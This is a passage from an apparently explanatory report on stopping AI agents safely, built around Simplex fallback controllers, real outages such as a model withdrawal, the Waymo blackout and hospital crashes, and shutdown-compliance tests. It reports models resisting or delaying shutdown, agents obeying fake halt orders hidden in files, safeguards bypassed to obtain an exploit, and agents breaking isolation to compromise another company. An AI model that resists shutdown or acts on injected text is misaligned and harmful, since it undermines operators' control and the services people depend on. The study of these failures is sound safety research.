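Control must therefore pass to the fallback by the time the level reaches 2 m, but in practice the threshold should be higher. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique of shrinking the recoverable set by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long the decision module waits between checks. If the module reads the level every half hour, the level could be just above 2 m at one reading and almost 0.25 m lower at the next, so the threshold should be 2.25 m. If the gauge may also read 0.1 m too high, the threshold should be 2.35 m. If the level could fall by 0.8 m an hour on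 a hot evening, the threshold becomes 1 + 0.8 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 3.1 m.

Abdi and colleagues describe another rule. Before each period, the decision module calculates what could happen if the complex controller ran for that period and the fallback then took over. Suppose the town's module decides every hour. If the level is 2.6 m, the agent could at worst let it fall to 2.1 m, and the crew would still be in time. If the level is 2.4 m, it could fall to 1.9 m, so the module hands over to the fallback immediately.

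With either rule, the town keeps its water even if the agent's goals are bad. An agent that let the tank run down would lose control while the crew could still act, whether it was trying to provoke a shutdown or wanted to stay on.

For the unpractised crew, the threshold would be above the top of the tank, so a Simplex design would never let the agent run the pumps. The town would learn this before it came to rely on the agent. But designers don't always make this calculation. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing methods for designing backup controllers don't account for a deadline for correcting an unsafe course.

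### What can defeat the fallback

According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex controller can't corrupt the simple one or stop it from running correctly and on time. This is difficult when both controllers share a computer. Abdi and colleagues note that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so an operating system crash could stop the simple controller too. They add a hardware timer that restarts the whole computer and reloads its software from read-only memory. If the restart is quick enough, the physical system isn't affected.

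Nesti and colleagues run the AI and the safety functions in two isolated environments on the same chip. The safety side reads the sensors and operates the motors, so the AI's commands must pass through it. In experiments with a balancing pendulum and a small rover, the safety side's fallback prevented failures caused by the AI.

These safeguards can all fail if a sensor is faulty. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, explains that Simplex can protect only properties that the system can observe, and that an early prototype, which also balanced a pendulum, could not have handled a corrupt sensor. If the town's gauge stuck at 3 m, the decision module might leave the agent in control until the tank was empty.

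Safety equipment can also be attacked deliberately. Perez recounts how, in 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down. AI agents can also attack other systems. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test found a way around the barriers meant to isolate them from one another, and 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of another company, Hugging Face. The best reason not to dismiss the agent's attitude to shutdown is that a decision module that copes with a faulty agent may not withstand a capable one trying to disable it.

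### Requirements that an operator can test

Graceful degradation means losing functions in a planned order, so that the most important ones continue. Simplex divides a system's features into a minimal set, which the simple controller maintains, and a desired set, which only the complex controller provides. Perez applies a similar idea to institutions, proposing that hospitals, banks and utilities should sustain a defined minimum service when an AI system stops. A hospital, for example, would still need to be able to triage patients.

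Safety engineering suggests four requirements that would make this testable, although engineers mostly developed these ideas for other kinds of equipment.

| Requirement | In the town | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the functions | The hospital and fire hydrants come first, then houses, then saving money by pumping when electricity is cheap | Stop the agent and check that the savings go first and the hospital's supply never fails |
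| Limit the takeover time | The crew controls the pumps within two hours | Stop the agent without warning and time the crew |
| Share no model or provider with the AI | The pumps have manual controls, and the tank has a gauge that works offline | Disconnect the provider's services and run the pumps for a day |
| Hold regular drills | Every shift runs the pumps by hand four times a year | Compare each shift's latest time with the two-hour limit |

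The takeover time should be measured from when the agent stops, because the tank starts draining before anyone notices. If the crew needs 90 minutes at the pumps but hears about the problem 45 minutes late, it misses the limit. Crews also lose skills they don't use, so one good test result soon goes out of date. Since a test could cut off the water, the operator should begin with a full tank and keep the agent ready to resume.

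A second copy of the agent would not be an independent fallback. *GURU* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for engineering and operations, notes that the main worry about digital controls in nuclear plants is software faults that affect every identical copy. The established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) likewise recommends different algorithms or sensors, because learned components are prone to shared faults. A different model from the same provider would not be independent either, since a provider can withdraw several models at once, as Anthropic did with two in June 2026.

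### Learned controllers and language-model agents

The evidence for Simplex is strongest for AI controllers that steer physical machines. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) applies it to a mobile robot whose main controller learned to follow a path by imitation. The decision module chooses among several fallbacks and works out the safe region as conditions change. The robot stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults. The module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the time available for each decision.

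Handing control back to the AI also needs care. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can make a system unstable. One remedy is to wait for a comfortable margin before returning control. The town could take control from the agent at 2 m and return it at 3.5 m, which would keep control from passing repeatedly between the crew and the agent around 2 m.

Work on language models uses the structure of Simplex, but with weaker guarantees. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for using large general-purpose models in physical systems, separates capability from authority, so a simpler component can take control from the model even when the model is the most capable part of the system. In *GURU*, a rules engine sits between the AI agents and validated tools, such as a collision-avoidance algorithm.

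*ADMITBench* (2026) tests advice that language models give about industrial equipment. A separate evaluator decides whether each recommendation is eligible for use and, if it isn't, reports the first check it failed. The benchmark doesn't switch controllers in real time or have the formal guarantees of a verified system. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) describes a similar gate for AI agents that propose changes to cloud computing systems, but this gate gives only probabilistic assurance that a change is correct. Engineers have no formula for whether an agent has wrongly predicted what a software change will do, as they have for when a tank will run dry.

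### Tasks with no simpler controller

Simplex needs a simple controller that can keep the system safe, and some tasks may not have one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* emphasises that the fallback doesn't have to perform as well as the AI. The town's crew can keep the tank filled even if it can't plan around electricity prices. But a hospital might rely on an AI agent to defend its network against attackers who also use AI. Disconnecting the network is simple and would keep the attackers out, but it could also cut doctors off from patient records. If no person or simpler program can fend off the attacks, the hospital has no good fallback.

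Even when a simple fallback controller exists, engineers may not be able to prove which situations it can recover from. Nesti and colleagues point out that for some complex systems, it is difficult to write equations that cover the unsafe situations the system might meet. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) adds that recovery regions based on scoring functions like xᵀPx tend to be conservative, leaving out states from which the fallback could recover. The decision module then takes control from the AI more often than necessary, and the service loses some of the AI's benefit.

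Operators can avoid depending on an irreplaceable agent by keeping the service within the fallback's limits. Sha says the 777's normal controller should likewise keep the aircraft within the range that its backup can handle. Operators give up some performance for this safety, and they may have to give up more as a service grows. If the town expanded until the undisturbed tank fell by 1.5 m an hour, the threshold would be 1 + 1.5 × 2 = 4 m, the height of a full tank. The agent could no longer run the pumps safely, even though the crew responded as quickly as before. The town could build a bigger tank, install a simple automatic controller or limit the number of new houses. If it did none of these and left the agent in charge, no one could take over in time when the agent stopped.

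## What sudden stops cost the people who depend on a system

No operator has reported running a shutdown-seeking system, so evidence about how an outage of one would harm the people who depend on it has to come from systems that stopped for other reasons. In four recent cases, a government order took two AI models offline, a faulty update crashed hospital computers, a power cut left driverless taxis stopped in the road, and a fault on one power line caused a large group of data centres to disconnect from the grid at the same time.

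A faulty update isn't timed to cause harm, but an agent that seeks shutdown might choose the moment when refusing to shut it down would be most dangerous. These cases may therefore understate the harm from a stop that an agent provokes. They also leave out the possibility that a stop prevents something worse than the outage it causes.

### Two AI models withdrawn in an evening

On Tuesday, June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. That Friday, the US government ordered the company to bar foreign nationals from both models, effective immediately. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including users the order did not cover.

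The 90 minutes' notice mentioned in some accounts of the episode was a deadline for the provider, not a *wind-down* for customers, meaning a limited period between an order to stop and the actual stop in which they could hand work over. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at the company, that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. The models stayed up past that deadline. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and users lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic told customers that it had to disable the models "abruptly".

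Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers found automated work frozen mid-task and that companies rushed to substitute rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. A programmer can usually read half-finished code and carry on. A crew taking over from a frozen pump controller would have a harder job, because the pumps and the tank level keep changing while they work out what the controller was doing.

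Infrastructure operators were among the organisations that stood to lose from the order. Shortly before it, Anthropic had invited about 150 more organisations to join Project Glasswing, which gives defenders early access to its Mythos models. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, most of them provide critical infrastructure in industries including power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access, so some may not have had it yet when the order came.

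The organisations that had access mostly used Mythos to find weaknesses in software and test their defences, as a former White House cyber official says in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Any harm from losing such a tool comes weeks or months later, when an attacker uses a flaw that the defenders would otherwise have found and fixed. Services such as water keep running in the meantime. More than a hundred technology and security executives asked the government to lift the order because it had taken the best models away from defenders. That loss is real, but nobody has measured it, and it would be hard to trace a later attack to an interrupted search.

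### Who still had a fallback

Many customers could fall back on a model that was only slightly worse, because Anthropic's other models kept working throughout. Some early Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview, an earlier version. The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* names two of them: Cisco, which makes network equipment, and Dragos, which protects industrial control systems. Parts of the US National Security Agency lost Mythos 5 but may have been able to keep using earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026).

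The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was invited to join Glasswing but then learned that it would not get access. According to The Next Web, it wasn't clear how Anthropic was deciding who could keep the preview. An operator making plans in May could not have known whether its fallback would still be available after a stop in June. All of these fallbacks also came from Anthropic, which had just withdrawn the main model. They worked because the order named only two models, and they would have failed if Anthropic's whole service had gone down.

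### Eighteen days without the model

Anthropic restored access in stages. On June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a limited group, which Anthropic described as US organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure" (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back on July 1. Perez calls this a structured reopening that depended on evidence, and finds that existing rules for stopping AI almost entirely neglect reopening.

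When Fable 5 came back, Anthropic had added a classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks risky requests, to deal with the weakness that had worried the government. The company acknowledges that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to an older model instead. An operator who restarts an agent after such a change is therefore restarting a somewhat different system, and would be wise to test it before giving it back control of the pumps.

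Suppose the example town had run its pump controller on Fable 5. Crews would have had to run the pumps by hand from the night of June 12 until July 1, which is more than 18 days, or at least 54 eight-hour shifts. A drill that times how fast a crew can take over doesn't test whether the town has enough people to keep going that long.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 is good evidence of how quickly a stop by a provider can reach every customer, and of how long it can last. Neither Anthropic nor the US senators who later complained about the withdrawal describe any public service failing because of it. But this is weak evidence that such stops are harmless, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and hardly anybody can have forgotten how they worked without it. The episode can't show the harm of losing a system people have depended on for years.

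The senators were more worried about what customers would do next. In a letter published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five of them warn that infrastructure operators and other users will "plan around that uncertainty" if they can't predict whether they will keep access. Customers might keep American models out of critical work, or choose Chinese ones. The senators see this as a loss to the country's competitiveness. A safety engineer might welcome part of it, because every operator should have planned for the sudden loss of a model before connecting it to anything important. Switching to another single supplier, however, would not help.

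### A faulty update in hospitals

The CrowdStrike outage of July 19, 2024 shows what happens when a supplier's software stops in hundreds of hospitals on the same day, although no AI agent was involved. CrowdStrike, a security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their computers. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, the update crashed 45,000 computers, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. Staff moved from electronic records to paper.

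The product that failed was meant to protect the computers. A shutdown goal would likewise be a safety measure that can take down the service it is meant to protect.

A 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* estimated that the CrowdStrike outage disrupted services at 759 or more US hospitals. The researchers probed hospitals' internet-facing services from outside to find ones that had stopped responding. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, they found 1,098 services with measurable disruption and classed 239 (22%) as patient-facing, 169 (15%) as relevant to hospital operations and 58 (5%) as relevant to research. More than half fell into none of these groups.

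The method can undercount or overcount the disruption. A scan from outside misses crashed ward computers that have no internet-facing service. It also doesn't show why a service stopped responding, and some may have failed because of a separate Microsoft cloud outage at about the same time, or for ordinary reasons. More importantly, a service can stop responding without a patient coming to harm. The study is useful for showing how widespread the failure was, but it doesn't count delayed operations or deaths.

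Paper was a useful fallback because it needs no supplier and staff can start using it at once. But once the computers were running again, Mass General Brigham had to hurry to bring its electronic records up to date. Suppose a hospital department writes 40 notes an hour on paper for 12 hours. If staff can type up 20 of those 480 notes an hour on top of their normal work, they need another 24 hours to catch up. Until they finish, the stop can still endanger patients, because a doctor who opens an electronic record may not see a drug that a colleague gave that morning.

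Paper also replaces only some of what a computer does. If a hospital had come to rely on an AI system to decide which scans a specialist should look at first, staff could still keep records of the scans on paper when the system stopped, but someone would have to remember how to decide the order.

### When every car stops to ask

Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car requests confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and it waits for a reply. This is reasonable for one car on an ordinary day, because the delay is short and the car doesn't hit anyone.

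On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) described what followed in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first traffic lights went dark at around noon, and for some hours its driverless cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m., the cars' requests for confirmation rose far above normal and replies slowed, leaving some cars waiting at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service less than an hour later, at about 5:55 p.m.

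A simple calculation shows how that can happen without anything new going wrong. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds to deal with a request, so that together they can handle 20 a minute. At 15 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 25 a minute, the backlog grows by five every minute. After half an hour there are 150 requests waiting, and the next car to ask will wait

150 ÷ 20 = 7.5 minutes.

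Cars that stand still also make the traffic worse, and worse traffic can produce more situations in which a car needs help.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car, which fits the remainder. Its figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis seems to be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars.

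A small number of those cars did most of the known harm. At least three got in the way of emergency services. One ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. An average over all 829 cars would barely show this harm. Whether a stopped car is in a safe state depends on whether an ambulance is behind it, which the car may be unable to detect.

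These figures don't show how much of the day's congestion Waymo caused. The blackout would have jammed the streets anyway, and police were directing traffic. Waymo points out that its count of stops includes cars held up by ordinary traffic or other drivers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars also successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions. But the company declined to tell the city's supervisors how long its disabled cars had blocked the road, which would be the most important figure.

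Waymo ended the service in stages. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Simply cutting every car's power would have left them all in the road. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports renewed calls for stricter regulation of robotaxis. Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there request help less often.

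During the San Francisco blackout, hundreds of Waymo cars needed answers from a small pool of remote workers at the same time and for the same reason. Waymo's remedy is for the cars to ask less during a blackout, when people are hardest to reach. This is probably right for traffic lights, but it weakens human control over the fleet in an emergency, when it is most wanted. That is a problem for anyone who wants AI agents to wait for a person's approval. The off-switch model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't cover this situation, because it has one agent asking one human, with no penalty for asking. The alternative to Waymo's remedy is to pay for enough remote workers to handle the worst day, most of whom would have little to do on other days.

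### Data centres that leave the grid together

Switching off computing on a large enough scale can disturb the electricity grid as well as cut off the services that run on it. *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* (2025), an incident review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes one such event. On July 10, 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand in northern Virginia dropped off the grid within a short time. That is more than most nuclear reactors produce.

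The incident began when a surge arrester failed on a transmission line. Automatic equipment tried several times to restore the line, and each attempt caused another brief dip in voltage, for a total of six in 82 seconds. Data centres protect their computers from such dips by switching to batteries and generators. At some of them, equipment counted the dips and, after three within a minute, kept the site on backup power until somebody reconnected it by hand. Each data centre was protecting itself sensibly, but together they removed a city's worth of demand that the grid's operators had not expected to lose.

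When demand suddenly disappears, power stations briefly produce more than is being used, so frequency and voltage rise. In this incident, frequency rose only slightly, to about 60.05 hertz, but local voltage went roughly 7% above normal, and operators had to take equipment out of service to bring it down. Nobody lost power. NERC was concerned that data centres are growing and that a bigger simultaneous loss could be much harder to absorb. In September 2025 it issued an alert recommending how grid companies should study and connect such large users.

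The computers in Virginia mostly kept running, since the point of backup power is to keep them on. From the grid's side, though, a data centre that moves to its own generators looks the same as one that has switched off. The comparison with AI shutdown therefore holds for the electricity system, but only for very large stops. If one agent keeps eight chips busy at a kilowatt each, it uses 8 kilowatts, and it would take

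1,500,000 kW ÷ 8 kW = 187,500

such agents stopping together to match the event. Even the withdrawal of a popular model need not come close, because the chips still draw some power when idle and the provider can give them other work.

The danger is greater if somebody cuts the power to whole data centres to stop an AI system, or if one very large system shuts itself down. A system that filled several data centres could meet Goldstein and Robinson's threshold definition of shutdown by dropping to zero in a second, but that would be the worst way to shut down for the grid. Reducing a 1,500-megawatt load by 100 megawatts a minute would take 15 minutes and give power stations time to adjust. Whether a 15-minute delay is acceptable depends on the reason for stopping the system.

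### Can people still do the work?

When an AI system stops, the people who take over need the skills to do its work, and using AI may weaken those skills. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the screen (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). Doctors still did some examinations without the AI after it was introduced, and the researchers compared these with examinations from the three months before.

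Before they started using the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they had used it, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) when working without it. The drop is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true drop could be anywhere from small to large.

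Critics have pointed to other possible explanations. Nobody randomly assigned patients to the earlier or later period, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The centres also did far more colonoscopies after introducing the AI, so the doctors may have been busier and more tired. The study included only 19 doctors, all experienced. And finding fewer adenomas is not the same as missing cancers. The result is a good reason to worry about lost skill, but it falls well short of proving that AI caused the loss.

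The study may understate the risk. If the doctors' skill declined even though they still worked without the AI for a large share of their patients, a crew that never works without its agent could lose more skill. The study also doesn't cover speed, which matters more than accuracy when a tank is draining.

The most careful measurements of how quickly people take over from an automated system come from driving. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulator travelling at 70 miles an hour and asked them at intervals, with no emergency, to take back control from the car. The median response time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. The slowest response took nearly 26 seconds. At 70 miles an hour a car covers 31 metres a second, so the typical reader travelled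 about 190 metres before taking over, and the slowest driver about 800.

In an emergency, drivers might have taken control faster, or grabbed the wheel before they understood the situation. The study measured when drivers took control, not whether they were ready to drive well. For an operator, the most useful finding is probably how much the times varied. If a system allowed only the median time, half of the drivers would need longer. Someone planning a town's fallback should likewise allow for the slowest crew on the worst shift, rather than the average of several good drills.

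People who rely on automation also lose some skills more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position, deciding what to do next and noticing that an instrument had failed.

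If the same is true of a water crew, a drill in which they start and stop a pump by hand would not test the skill they are most likely to have lost. They might work the controls well but not know which pump to run at three in the morning, or fail to notice that the level gauge had stuck. A better drill would take away the agent's displays and plans as well as its control of the pumps, so that the crew had to work out the state of the network themselves.

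### Time to harm and takeover time compared

For the example town both times are known, because they are made up. The real cases are much less tidy.

| Case | How soon harm followed | What took over, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | No failure of a public service reported; any harm from unfixed software flaws would come later | Other models, at once for some users; the withdrawn models after 14 to 18 days |
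| CrowdStrike in hospitals | Not measured | Paper at Mass General Brigham, followed by a backlog of records |
| Waymo | Minutes for an ambulance behind a stopped car | Remote workers, slower than usual; people retrieved at least 63 cars |
| Virginia data centres | Voltage rose almost at once, without a blackout | Automatic controls first, then grid operators |
| Drivers in a simulator | Seconds, if the road ahead is blocked | Medians of 4.6 and 6.1 seconds; nearly 26 at worst |
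| Town with a full tank | 6 hours | 2 hours with a practised crew, 8 with an unpractised one |

None of the real stops has good measurements of both times. Investigators counted the systems that went down, which is easier than finding out when somebody first came to harm. Without both times, a claim that it is safe to switch the agent off is a guess, even if every previous stop went well.

The cases suggest that a plan for one stop can fail badly when many systems stop together. The town's practised crew can take control of the pumps in two hours, four hours before the taps would run dry. Suppose five towns share that crew and run their pumps on the same model. Each town could pass a drill on its own. But if the model is withdrawn from all five at once, the crew must spend two hours in each town before it can leave the pumps on a fixed setting and move to the next. It gets control in the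 third town after six hours, just as the taps would have run dry. The fourth town goes without water for two hours and the fifth for four.

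## Wrongful stops and missed stops

A wrongful stop happens when people switch off an AI system that they should have left running. A missed stop happens when a dangerous system keeps running, either because nobody ordered it to stop or because the order didn't work. A stop that causes harm may still be right. For example, switching off the agent that runs two towns' pumps may be right, even if it leaves them without water for a few hours, if the agent would have done something worse.

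### How strong the evidence has to be

Suppose stopping a system costs C, whether or not it was dangerous, and leaving a dangerous system running does harm H. If the probability that the system is dangerous is *p*, leaving it on has an expected cost of *p*H. Stopping it is therefore better when *p*H > C, which means

*p* > C/H.

Say a dangerous agent in charge of a big city's water would do \$2 billion of harm, and a sudden stop would cost \$20 million. The threshold is 20 million ÷ 2 billion, or 1%. If the city has a fallback that cuts the cost of a stop to \$500,000, the threshold drops to 0.025%, or one chance in 4,000.

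A good fallback makes outages cheaper, so people can stop the agent on weaker evidence. An engineer who sees a one-in-500 chance that somebody has tampered with the agent should leave it on if a stop costs \$20 million, but switch it off if a stop costs \$500,000.

Near the threshold, nearly all stops are wrongful. If the city stopped the agent every time the danger reached one chance in 4,000, it would make about 3,999 wrongful stops for each necessary one, and the 4,000 stops would cost \$2 billion in total, equal to the harm they prevented. So finding out afterwards that an agent was harmless doesn't show that stopping it was a mistake. But a manager who has ordered ten wrongful stops will probably find it hard to order another.

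The rule assumes that a stop prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only half, the threshold doubles. In a water network, C also changes from hour to hour with the tank level, so the same evidence can justify a stop at noon but not at three in the morning.

The US government's order against Fable 5 shows how people can disagree about all of these quantities. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. A report from Amazon researchers prompted the order. They had got past the model's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested weaker models and found that many could identify the same flaws and all could write the same exploit. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have used another model,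 and the stop prevented very little.

Anthropic also objected that one narrow finding should not be enough to recall a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which is an argument about C. The company had an obvious interest in both arguments. But C fell on Anthropic and its customers rather than on the government. An operator who loses money during every outage will tend to order too few stops, and somebody who can order a stop without bearing the losses will tend to order too many.

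Anthropic applies similar reasoning to much smaller stops in its safeguards. When it launched Fable 5, it set the model's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, and they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic doesn't describe this as a ratio of harms, but a wrongful block does little harm because an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers can therefore block a request on fairly weak suspicion.

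### Orders that agents don't follow

The rule is no use if the agent keeps going after somebody orders it to stop. In experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, models had to accept shutdown partway through a series of maths problems, and Grok 4 was the least compliant. Thorstad reports that it resisted 67% of the time even after being told to allow shutdown if that interrupted its work. Telling it that shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction" cut this to 2%.

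The Google DeepMind researchers who blamed unclear instructions also told three leading models that they were being shut down so that a more capable system could replace them. None of the three resisted. A model with a strong drive to survive should have been especially likely to resist when given that reason, so the result supports the researchers' explanation.

This is only partly reassuring for an operator. A pump controller might have dozens of standing instructions, such as never letting the tank fall below 2 m, and nobody can foresee every way one of them might conflict with a stop order. If unclear instructions cause systems to miss stops, a complicated service will probably miss some.

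### 63,000 interrupted tasks

In October 2026, Biyani and colleagues published ShutdownMod, a much larger test that can use any recording of an agent at work to check whether a model will stop when asked. It cuts the recording off at a random point, inserts a request to shut down, and gives the result to a model, which has to respond as if it had been doing the work. The researchers used 50 recordings from each of three sources, six differently worded requests, ten cut-off points and seven models, for a total of 63,000 tests.

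Each shutdown request came with a digital signature, and the model already had the information it needed to recognise the trusted operator's key. It could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for the signature to be checked before deciding. A reply counted as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused or tried to continue the task.

The non-compliance rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench Verified (bug-fixing tasks), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' sessions with coding agents). Three open-weight models accounted for most of the non-compliance. On Terminal-Bench 2, Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 8.5% and Kimi K3 3.9%. The other four models never exceeded 1.1%.

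These rates leave out empty or garbled replies that neither stopped nor continued the task. An operator would have to count those as missed stops, since the agent has not confirmed that it is stopping. When they are included, 3.2%, 9.7% and 3.3% of the requests in the three settings did not produce a valid stop. Fable 5 had no non-compliant replies on Terminal-Bench, but it gave no valid decision 6.1% of the time.

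Many of the failures would also be hard to notice. On the two benchmarks, most non-compliant replies contained the next command for the task and no refusal, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed them. The most common reason models gave on Terminal-Bench was that the request looked suspicious. Other replies put the task first. Kimi received a warning that its computing budget was nearly used up, along with an order to stop, and took it as a reason to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

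No point in a task was reliably the best time to interrupt. Qwen's non-compliance on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6% near the start of the recordings to 2.9% near the end, but DeepSeek's on SWE-bench rose from 1.6% to 6.1%.

The tests cover only software work, and the researchers blocked every command the models tried to run, so "stopping" meant giving the right reply. The tests don't show whether an agent would try to prevent people from sending the stop order. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Two other AI models, acting as judges, rated the benchmark tests as very likely to be evaluations, with average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1. The SWE-chat tests scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 the judges gave real interactions, so the SWE-chat results are probably the best guide to behaviour in real use.

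### Stop orders hidden in data

Before adding signatures, Biyani and colleagues ran a smaller version on the two benchmarks, sending the same requests as plain text that the models could not check. They also hid one of the requests, a message saying that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, in files and database results that the models read while working. The right response to the hidden message was to ignore it. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench.

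| Model | Non-compliant, signed | No valid stop, signed | No valid stop, unsigned | Hidden requests obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 26.1% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 28.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 5.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 1.2% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
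| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues compare the first column with the third, which makes signatures look better than they are, because garbled replies count as non-compliance only in the unsigned runs. Comparing the second column with the third is fairer, and it shows that signatures still helped six of the seven models, often a great deal. But DeepSeek failed to stop more than four times as often with signatures, perhaps because it struggled with the format the signed version required.

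The last column is the more worrying one for a public service. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always stopped when properly told to, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 hidden requests. Qwen ignored all 32 hidden requests but also nearly half of the proper unsigned ones. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents "trade one failure for the other" when they can't verify the sender.

The trade-off may be looser than that. On Terminal-Bench, the same emergency-halt message, unsigned but delivered in the normal way, stopped Kimi and DeepSeek every time and stopped Fable 5 96% of the time. These three models obeyed few of the hidden copies. They seem to have partly distinguished trustworthy messages from untrustworthy ones by where the text appeared. But each model received only 50 normal requests and 32 hidden ones, which is too few to rely on.

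An agent that readily stops gives attackers an easy way to disable a service. Someone could cut off a town's water by putting a fake halt order in something the agent reads, such as a customer complaint or a maintenance log, without breaking into the pump controls. They could also wait until the tank was low, when a stop would do the most harm.

Electricity companies already face a version of this problem. Smart meters often contain a switch that lets the company disconnect a customer remotely. According to *Delay Makes a Difference* (2013), researchers have warned that attackers could use these switches to cause blackouts, or turn many meters on and off together to disturb the grid's frequency.

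Fake orders can also lead to missed stops. Suppose one stop message in 1,000 is about a real danger. For the city with the good fallback, this is above the threshold of one in 4,000, so it should act on every message. If an attacker then increases the number of fakes tenfold, only about one message in 10,000 is real, and it's no longer worth acting on any of them. By then the fakes have already caused a string of outages, and the city will ignore real warnings too.

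### What a signature can't fix

A signature check should block most forged or reused shutdown requests. In ShutdownMod, each signature covers the exact wording of the request, the task and the time, so a forger can't produce a valid one without the operator's private key, and copying an old request into a new task won't work either. But Biyani and colleagues tested hidden requests only in the version without signatures, so this protection is likely but not proven.

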